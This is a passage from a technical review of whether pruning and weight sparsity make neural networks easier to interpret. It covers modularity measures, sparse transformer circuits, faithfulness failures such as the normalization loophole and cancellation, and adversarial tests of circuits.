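Superposition gives a general reason to worry that pruning could make networks harder to understand. If a pruned network has to represent the same features with fewer units, each unit may have to take part in representing more of them. One hypothesis in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) is that a network that loses parameters may have to learn compressed representations that obscure the concepts in it.

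Removing connections could have the opposite effect. In an earlier example, a network stored the same two properties as $u = p - q$ and $v = p + q$. A later unit needs two weights to recover $p$ from $u$ and $v$, but only one if $p$ has its own unit. A tight limit on the number of weights therefore favours giving each property its own unit, as long as there are enough units for all of them.

Both arguments depend on training, because pruning alone can't rearrange a network's features. If we remove half the units of the first hidden layer and don't retrain, the remaining units respond to every input exactly as before, so their meanings are neither clearer nor more obscure.

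### Modules in pruned networks

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm divided the neurons into four groups $X_1, \dots, X_4$, and they scored the division by

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

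where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the link strengths of each neuron in the group. If the links inside a group total 3 and those leaving it total 2, its term is $2/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.25$, because each inside link counts once for each of its two neurons. A lower n-cut means a more modular network.

Researchers trained small image classifiers, removed 90% of the weights during further training, and compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies are a necessary control because sparse graphs are easier to divide even when their links are random.

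| Images | n-cut, pruned networks | n-cut, shuffled copies | Networks more modular than all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Clothing | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

With four groups, an n-cut of 2 means about half of a typical group's link strength leads out of the group. Filan and colleagues therefore call the networks "still rather monolithic". On CIFAR-10, five of the ten networks were less modular than every shuffled copy of them. Training with dropout made the networks much more modular on all three datasets.

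Another of their experiments suggests that modules in the weights needn't represent concepts. They trained networks to memorize random labels for images of pure noise, which contained no concepts to learn. All ten networks trained without dropout were still more modular than their shuffled copies, and their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing.

The basic finding also holds in a much larger network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, an image transformer, and compared its n-cut with that of shuffled copies. The network's n-cut was lower by 0.27 before pruning, by 0.54 after Wanda had removed 70% of the weights, and by 1.03 after 90%. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the difference at 70% was 0.33, so most of the increase came from which weights were removed.

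### Units that match human concepts

Frankle and Bau tested whether pruning makes individual units easier to interpret. They used network dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active in an image with where people have marked a concept, such as "dog" or "striped". It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, and counts the unit as interpretable if the result is above 0.05. This threshold is low enough that a unit active on 100 pixels passes if only 20 of them fall on a dog that covers 300, since $20/380 = 0.053$.

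In "Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks" (2019), Jonathan Frankle and David Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each removal, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048 in the last group of layers, stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, it declined along with accuracy. Until accuracy fell, then, pruning made the units neither harder nor easier to interpret.

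After 89% of the weights were removed and the network was retrained from an early stage, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. This means a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept the same concept. Because this kind of pruning leaves every unit in place, the experiment can't show what happens when fewer units have to represent the same features. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters might give different results.

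In an earlier paper, *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) were more optimistic about removing filters. They pruned filters that responded to nearly the same visual pattern as others, and concluded that the smaller networks were easier for people to interpret. Removing near-duplicates does leave fewer filters to examine, but it doesn't show whether any remaining filter has a clearer meaning.

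Fine-tuning can itself change how well units separate classes, so comparing a pruned and fine-tuned network with the original doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. Zhang took the most important units for each class in DeiT-III's last block and measured how well they separated that class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 after pruning by 70% and fine-tuning, and 0.773 after fine-tuning without pruning.

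### What people make of the heat maps

Few studies have asked people whether pruned networks make more sense to them. In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked this through 37,500 small paid tasks on the website Mechanical Turk. They pruned and retrained VGG-16 on photographs in ten classes and made heat maps of the regions that most influenced its decisions. Participants saw a photograph with heat maps from two versions of the network and chose the heat map that seemed more reasonable.

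In a first study, 53.4% of those with a preference chose the network with half its weights over the original, and 52.9% chose the original over a network with 1/32 of its weights. Both preferences were slight, and in 39% of the answers to the first comparison, people saw no difference. People also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.13 for the heat-map answers and 0.09 for those in a larger follow-up.

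In another experiment, participants saw only the tenth of each image that mattered most to the network and had to name the object. They did better with the half-pruned network than with the original, which is more objective evidence that mild pruning helps. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image mattered to the network, not how its units used them. The experiment also didn't test whether participants could predict what the network would do with a new image.

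*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of whole filters in ResNet-18 also made heat maps sparser and more faithful. Zhang's results show how a faithfulness score can mislead. A common test deletes pixels in the order of importance given by the heat map and scores the map by how fast the network loses confidence. Pruned transformers scored better on this test because they were more fragile. They also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, and the map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%.

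### Training with most weights at zero

The best evidence that sparsity helps comes from networks that were sparse for much of their training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell steadily from 100%, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Every weight still received updates, so one that had been set to zero could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough.

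They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most places in the network. They kept one table dense, which adjusts the prediction according to the last token alone. With this table, the sparse weights did not have to store which tokens often follow each other.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A node in their circuits is much smaller than an attention head. It can be a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask of 0 or 1, where 0 fixes the node at its mean over the training text. Gao and colleagues learn these masks by gradient descent, much as DiscoGP does, to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. They look for the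 smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Before measuring this loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues found that replacing the activations of removed parts with those from a run on a similar input, as Edge Pruning does, made good scores easier to get but left gaps in the circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both versions of each example use the same variable name, so swapping in activations from the other version never removes the name, and the circuit can omit the part that copies it. Using the mean activations over all training text instead does remove the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

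### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At a given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Fixing a circuit's nodes at their mean values while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

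Part of the difference may come from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If 100 nodes feed another 100, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them, many of which may hardly matter. A model with 1% of its weights has about 100. Comparing the number of nodes, or removing unnecessary edges from both circuits, would show how much simpler the computation itself is.

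The individual circuits are stronger evidence. One of them decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
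3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the last token. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

If the second signal is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the head gives the opening mark 90% of its attention, the last token receives about 0.9 or −0.9. Gao and colleagues used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes. Only 41 edges in the whole network connect to the four main components, and 9 of them belong to this circuit, so someone might have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

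Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a kind of error the model would make. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. Two open brackets among 8 tokens give 0.25, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. The complete, unpruned model did make this error on long lists. Gao and colleagues could also fool the model into closing a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

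Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day for each. They did not test whether other people could use the explanations. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes, and some nodes with a clear role in one task did other things elsewhere. The circuits also did much worse when removed nodes were given values from random training text instead of their mean values. Jacob Drori has since challenged the circuits' faithfulness to the models, as the next section discusses.

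### What the sparsity costs

For a model of fixed size, a smaller share of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. This fits the argument about superposition, because extra units let the model separate its concepts and the limit on weights discourages it from spreading each concept across many units.

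Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues think models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the extra computation and the limit on size as problems.

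The method is still useful for research on small models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used it, with 75% of the weights at zero, to get circuits small enough to compare across stages of training.

### Pruning an ordinary network

Gao and colleagues' models learned their tasks under a limit on weights, so their results don't show that pruning an ordinary network makes it easier to understand. Zhang tested whether it does by adapting their method to find circuits in DeiT-III before and after pruning. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's own decisions about whether an image belonged to a particular class, such as American alligator.

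For 100 classes, Zhang compared circuits that matched their respective networks equally well. The last two columns describe networks pruned with Wanda, which Zhang then fine-tuned.

| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes in a circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They had slightly more nodes than the original network's circuits, and fine-tuning without pruning accounted for some, but not most, of that increase. Even the original circuits averaged about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read one as they might read the circuit for quotation marks.

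These circuits did capture something that each class depended on. After pruning 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, Zhang restored the missing weights inside one class's original circuit. Across all classes, this undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. For the alligator class, pruning had lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring its circuit brought accuracy back to 92%.

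When nodes are removed, normalization amplifies the remaining ones, as it does after an attention head is deleted. Zhang limited this effect because it could otherwise make pruned circuits look smaller than the original network's. Absolute circuit sizes also depended on the penalty and on the values inserted for removed nodes.

Zhang suggests that a network trained with a limit on its weights can organize its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that formed without one. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in subject, size and task. Training the same image transformer with sparse weights from the start would test the idea better, but Zhang hasn't done this.

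There may be other ways to get smaller circuits from an ordinary network. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Zhang, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of trained language models in terms of sparse factors and found smaller circuits of equal fidelity. Unlike pruning, which keeps the original units, this method creates new ones.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at each layer. They ran both models on code with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single-quote character. The same procedure worked less well on a second task. The first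 result suggests that the two models represent quote type in related ways, but successfully changing one feature doesn't show that the dense model uses the whole sparse circuit.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for a description of each weight that holds across all of a model's usual text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for recognizing such tokens.

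To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where rule $f$ applies, the rule's recovery is

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A rule is good if restoring the weight only on the tokens it applies to recovers at least 0.75 of the lost performance, while restoring the weight on all other tokens recovers at most 0.25. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, since restoring the weight on every token would recover all of the lost performance without explaining anything. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight on those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it on the others recovered none.

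The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good rule, first on the text used to find the rule and then on ten new samples, where the rule had to succeed reliably.

| Model | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Comparing Gao and colleagues' model with Pythia is less fair because they were trained on different kinds of text, and rules about single tokens may suit Python code better than general writing.

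A dense model also spreads its computation across many more weights, so each weight tends to have a smaller effect that is harder to measure and describe. Groups of these weights might still have clear meanings. Even in the best sparse model, the method found no reliable rule for 85% of the nonzero weights. Some of them may follow rules that the method can't express, such as one that depends on whether a phrase refers to a person.

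The rules can add detail to a neuron's apparent meaning. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed simply to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine incoming weights distinguished numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. However, the rules describe only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not what the model does with it there.

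## Whether a pruned circuit was in the original model

The case for treating a pruned circuit as an explanation is a short argument:

1. The circuit is a subset of the network's own units and connections.
2. It does the task without the rest of the network.
3. It is small.
4. Therefore, it is how the network does the task.

The first three statements can all be true while the fourth is false. A search picks its circuit from the possible subsets of units because that circuit does the task. A network with 10,000 units has about $3\times10^{33}$ subsets of just ten units, and some of these may do the task in a way that the whole network never uses.

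Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by each of five weights (0.9, −0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.8) and adds the results, so its output is $y = 1.1x$. Keeping only 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 gives $y = x$, and keeping only −0.7 and −0.3 gives $y = -x$. Anyone looking for a circuit that reverses the sign of its input would find one, even though the full network preserves the sign.

The same thing happens in much larger networks. Zhou and others (2019) and Ramanujan and others (2020) found masks that made networks with random weights good at classifying images, without training the weights. A random network has learned nothing about images, so the information about the task must come from the choice of mask.

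DiscoGP learns a separate mask for every weight. Millions of on/off choices may be enough to build a circuit from unrelated parts, so its perfect accuracy on the two-name task is weak evidence that GPT-2 already contained the circuit. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would show how much accuracy the masks can produce on their own. A method that chooses among whole attention heads has far fewer options, but it can still find a circuit that the original model didn't contain.

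### A circuit for a nonsense task

Jacob Drori tested the pruning method that Gao and colleagues used on their weight-sparse language models. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. In the first, the model reads a clause about someone such as Rita or Leo and has to continue with "she" or "he". Drori replicated much of the original result. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable.

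Drori then changed the first task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training on stories would not teach a model this rule. Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The model distinguishes men's names from women's and has ways to make any given word more likely, so the mask only had to connect the two. Drori found the difference in size somewhat reassuring, and it suggests pruning for a scrambled version of each task as a control and comparing the circuit sizes. If scrambled tasks need 30 nodes, a 10-node circuit for the real task is some evidence of a real mechanism, but a 30-node circuit is hardly any.

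### Parts that work differently after pruning

Even the circuits for real tasks didn't always work the way the original model did. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. This head attended strongly from the last token to the name in the original model, but equally to every token in the pruned model, because pruning had removed everything that directed its attention. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging their responses over the whole sentence gave a weak signal about the name's gender. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out the step in which the original model attends to the name.

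Some nodes also changed meaning. One detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Another indicated the gender of the first of two names after pruning, but in the original its value at the last token didn't depend on that name. A third example is less convincing because the node was higher for men's names than for women's in both models. It was positive for men's names before pruning and negative for women's names after.

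The clearest failure came from Drori's second task, which tests whether the model picks the pronoun for the first person named. If a clause about Leo is followed by one in which Mia urges someone to do something, the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman. Two rules give the correct pronoun for all of these sentences: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second. The rules give different pronouns when both people have the same gender.

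On same-gender sentences, the original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81, counting only "him" and "her", so it must have relied largely on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would. Nothing in the pruning data favoured the rule the model used. Adding same-gender sentences would exclude these circuits, but a researcher would need to have thought of the second rule to know to add them.

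Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean values. Drori thinks that using mean values might have produced more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The criticism also concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes models easier to understand.

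### The normalization loophole

Layer normalization can also help a pruned circuit perform well. When pruning makes the residual stream smaller, dividing by its size amplifies whatever remains. The same thing happens when a single head is deleted.

Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, giving a signal of 1, and the rest of the residual stream has length 10 at right angles to that direction. The stream's total length is about 10.05, so the signal after normalization is 0.10. Suppose pruning then keeps two of the ten nodes and very little else, which reduces the signal to 0.2 and the rest of the stream to length 0.5. The total length is now 0.54, so the signal after normalization is 0.37. The circuit's output favors the right answer almost four times as strongly as before, even though pruning removed four-fifths of the original signal.

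Drori closed this loophole by running the original model on the same input, saving the number it divided by, and using that number in the pruned model. In the example, this gives a signal of 0.02, so the circuit would have to keep more nodes. With this change, Drori's circuits became much larger for the same loss.

Fixing the scale didn't consistently make the circuits more faithful. It made them do better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, and suspects that luck in those settings may explain the difference. Fixing the scale still seems right, since the original model didn't have the extra amplification.

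### Several perfect circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every circuit, so their results didn't depend on a particular search method. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

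In the first example network in this reference, the unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ has more than one possible interpretation. It is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If any value above 0.5 counts as "on", the unit is an OR gate. If only values above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. The AND interpretation fails in that network, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ would then both be "off" for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which require different outputs. Later units often rule out some interpretations in this way, but many remained possible in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained.

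They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

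These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that does very little, and an explanation of a tiny network with four basic inputs can be tested in few ways. But two different algorithms that both pass every interchange intervention are harder to dismiss. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues question why one extra node should be enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

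Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. On that view, several circuits could be acceptable, but not the ones behind Drori's same-gender failures, because those made the wrong predictions.

### Different edges and a shared core

Two circuits with different connections may still describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models were given a sequence of random words, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and had to predict the next word. The words came from four bands, grouped by how common they were in the training text, plus a mixed set. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each model and word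 set, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either, while circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. The difference between bands is therefore real but tiny compared with the variation between runs. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a circuit found in one run did about as well on the data from another run on the same band.

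Makou and colleagues then started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words used to find them and by 73 points on the other words. If these edges had been specialized for rare or common words, they should have raised accuracy much less on the other words. To check the method, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and detected separate mechanisms in them using the same tests.

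The core's performance depends on how it is defined. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, but edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The same information seems to travel by several routes, and each run of ACDC keeps a different selection of them.

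A flaw in ACDC could recur in every run, so agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that the core explains the original model. Better evidence is that the core had a heavy concentration of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Researchers already had independent reasons to think that these heads copy in this way. But when Makou and colleagues set the removed edges to zero instead of using values from a corrupted input, the performance of the circuits in the three largest models fell almost to chance. The core therefore relies on the rest of the model to supply fairly normal activations.

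They also found that many evaluations include connections that aren't in the circuit being tested. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the listed edges, raises the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 points.

Some tasks seem to involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples before searching for circuits, because averaging over all of them can mix several mechanisms in one circuit. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the circuit for two operands didn't handle three. So it is worth testing every circuit on every variant of a task before deciding whether the differences matter.

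### Circuits that would fit any task

A circuit can be present in the original model, and necessary for the task, without saying much about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models. For each example they took the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. These are the results with EAP-IG:

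| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but deleting a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as deleting the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Deleting a whole MLP block can disrupt almost anything a model does, so we learn little about addition from finding one in its circuit. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples.

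Circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit). For the same task, the overlap between circuits from EAP-IG and another attribution method, RelP, was 0.23. Li and Subramani got similar results for consistency and specificity with mean ablation, so zero ablation doesn't explain those results.

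### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

The obvious response is to test a circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it, preferably inputs of a different kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) show why the kind of input matters in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and then simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket.

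One simplification kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine where the layer attends. On sequences whose nesting patterns had appeared in training, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

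Another simplification made each token attend only to its single best match. The simplified model agreed closely with the original except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often. Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in models they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. None of these experiments removed units, but a pruned circuit is also a simplified model, so a close match on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee a match on unfamiliar ones.

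*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes beyond test sets by requiring a proof. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit with the removed parts held at fixed values, and $\mathcal Z$ a continuous region of inputs, the circuit must satisfy

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal Z$$

This rules out a circuit that matches the network on the test inputs but fails on nearby ones. But it compares only outputs, so a circuit could pass while leaving out two large contributions that cancel each other throughout the region.

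### Cancellation and causal scrubbing

Suppose three units $A$, $B$ and $C$ contribute 3, −3 and 1 to an output $y$.

| Units removed | $y$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 |
| $A$ | −2 |
| $B$ | 4 |

A circuit containing only $C$ reproduces the output exactly, although $A$ and $B$ each have three times as much influence on the output as $C$. A search that favors small circuits will drop both $A$ and $B$, because removing them together doesn't change the output. In a large network, the search can choose among huge numbers of units whose effects happen to cancel in this way.

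Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others proposed in 2022, is a more demanding test than ablating everything outside the circuit at once. It starts from a hypothesis about what each part computes. If a node is supposed to carry only the type of quotation mark, the test replaces its activation with its activation on another text that has the same type of mark. It replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with their activations on random text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

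This can expose a cancellation only if the random values come from different texts. Let $A = 3s$ and $B = -3s$, where $s$ varies with the input. Their sum stays zero if both are replaced with their means, or with values from the same random text. But if $A$ comes from a text where $s$ is 1 and $B$ from one where $s$ is 2, the sum is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the circuit fails.

Gao and colleagues based their validation on causal scrubbing but settled for mean ablation, because even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. They acknowledge the objections that mean ablation can put a model in unnatural states and remove variation it depends on, but argue that the loss of faithfulness is modest. Drori suspects that full causal scrubbing may be too strict.

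### Removing any subset of the other parts

If the parts outside a circuit really don't matter, it should be possible to remove any of them, in any combination, and not just all of them together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method that splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, called subcomponents, which add up to the original weights. On each token, a subcomponent $c$ has an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and its weights are multiplied by

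$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A fully important subcomponent always stays intact, because $m_c$ is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. An unimportant one can be absent, present or partly present, and the model's output should hardly change.

In the example, treating $A$ and $B$ as unimportant allows a test with $r_A = 0$ and $r_B = 1$. This changes $y$ from 1 to −2, so the circuit must include both units. The test also makes the normalization loophole harder to exploit, because many of the permitted subsets leave the residual stream close to its usual size.

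Combining circuits found on single prompts can produce a circuit that fails on one of them. Suppose that on one prompt the circuit is just $C$, and on another it is $A$ and $C$. The combined circuit has $A$ and $C$ without $B$, and it outputs 4 on the first prompt instead of 1. This would not happen if the output on the first prompt stayed at 1 whichever subset of the components outside $C$ was removed.

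Nobody can test every combination, so the choice of tests matters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this line of work with a method that kept only the most important parts for each input. The method sometimes had to match internal activations as well as outputs, because the parts could otherwise produce the right outputs by a different computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable method that chose the values of $r$ at random between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives an error of $3(r_A - r_B)$, which has an average size of 1 and a worst case of 3. The gap can be far larger with thousands of parts, because random changes mostly offset one another. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary that uses gradients to search for the most damaging values.

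### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. In the first, they judged a circuit only by how well it worked alone. In the second, they also required it to withstand random and adversarial removals. The table gives the probability of "her" for each circuit.

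| What happens to the other subcomponents | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is much more confident than the model it is supposed to explain, and the adversary can destroy its prediction without changing any of its six parts. It still looks like an excellent explanation because one route through it carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another goes from the verb "lost" to a prediction that a pronoun will follow. It also works when "lady" replaces "princess".

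The six parts still matter in the full model. Deleting one of them changes the model's top prediction to "his", and the two routes they form are also the strongest in the larger circuit. But other parts matter too. Some favour other words, and the small circuit leaves out whatever normally limits their effect. Random removals weren't enough to reveal this, since a circuit pruned with them had 14 parts and also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary.

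Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects much of the research that uses masks to find circuits. That seems to include Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which replace or remove everything outside the final circuit at once. But the circuit of 150 isn't a complete account either. The adversary still lowers its prediction, and with the other parts removed it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the model's own 0.586, probably because the pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the model. Matching the model's full set of probabilities would remove that incentive.

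### When the adversary is too strong

An unrestricted adversary would also reject sound circuits. A network with superposition can contain far more mechanisms than it uses on any one input, and each idle mechanism still adds a little noise. This noise is normally harmless because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, but the adversary can choose to remove just the negative ones so that they no longer do.

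Suppose 1,000 idle parts each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. Removing the 500 or so negative contributions raises the output by about 5, which could easily change the answer. The strict test would include all 1,000 parts in the circuit, although none of them does anything useful on this input.

Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their decomposition with an adversary that must remove the same parts for every input in a batch. If the signs in the example vary independently across 100 inputs, removing a given part does harm on some inputs and helps on others, so the adversary's best choice raises the average output by only about 0.4. The adversary can still exploit a cancellation like the one between $A$ and $B$ if each unit keeps the same sign on most inputs.

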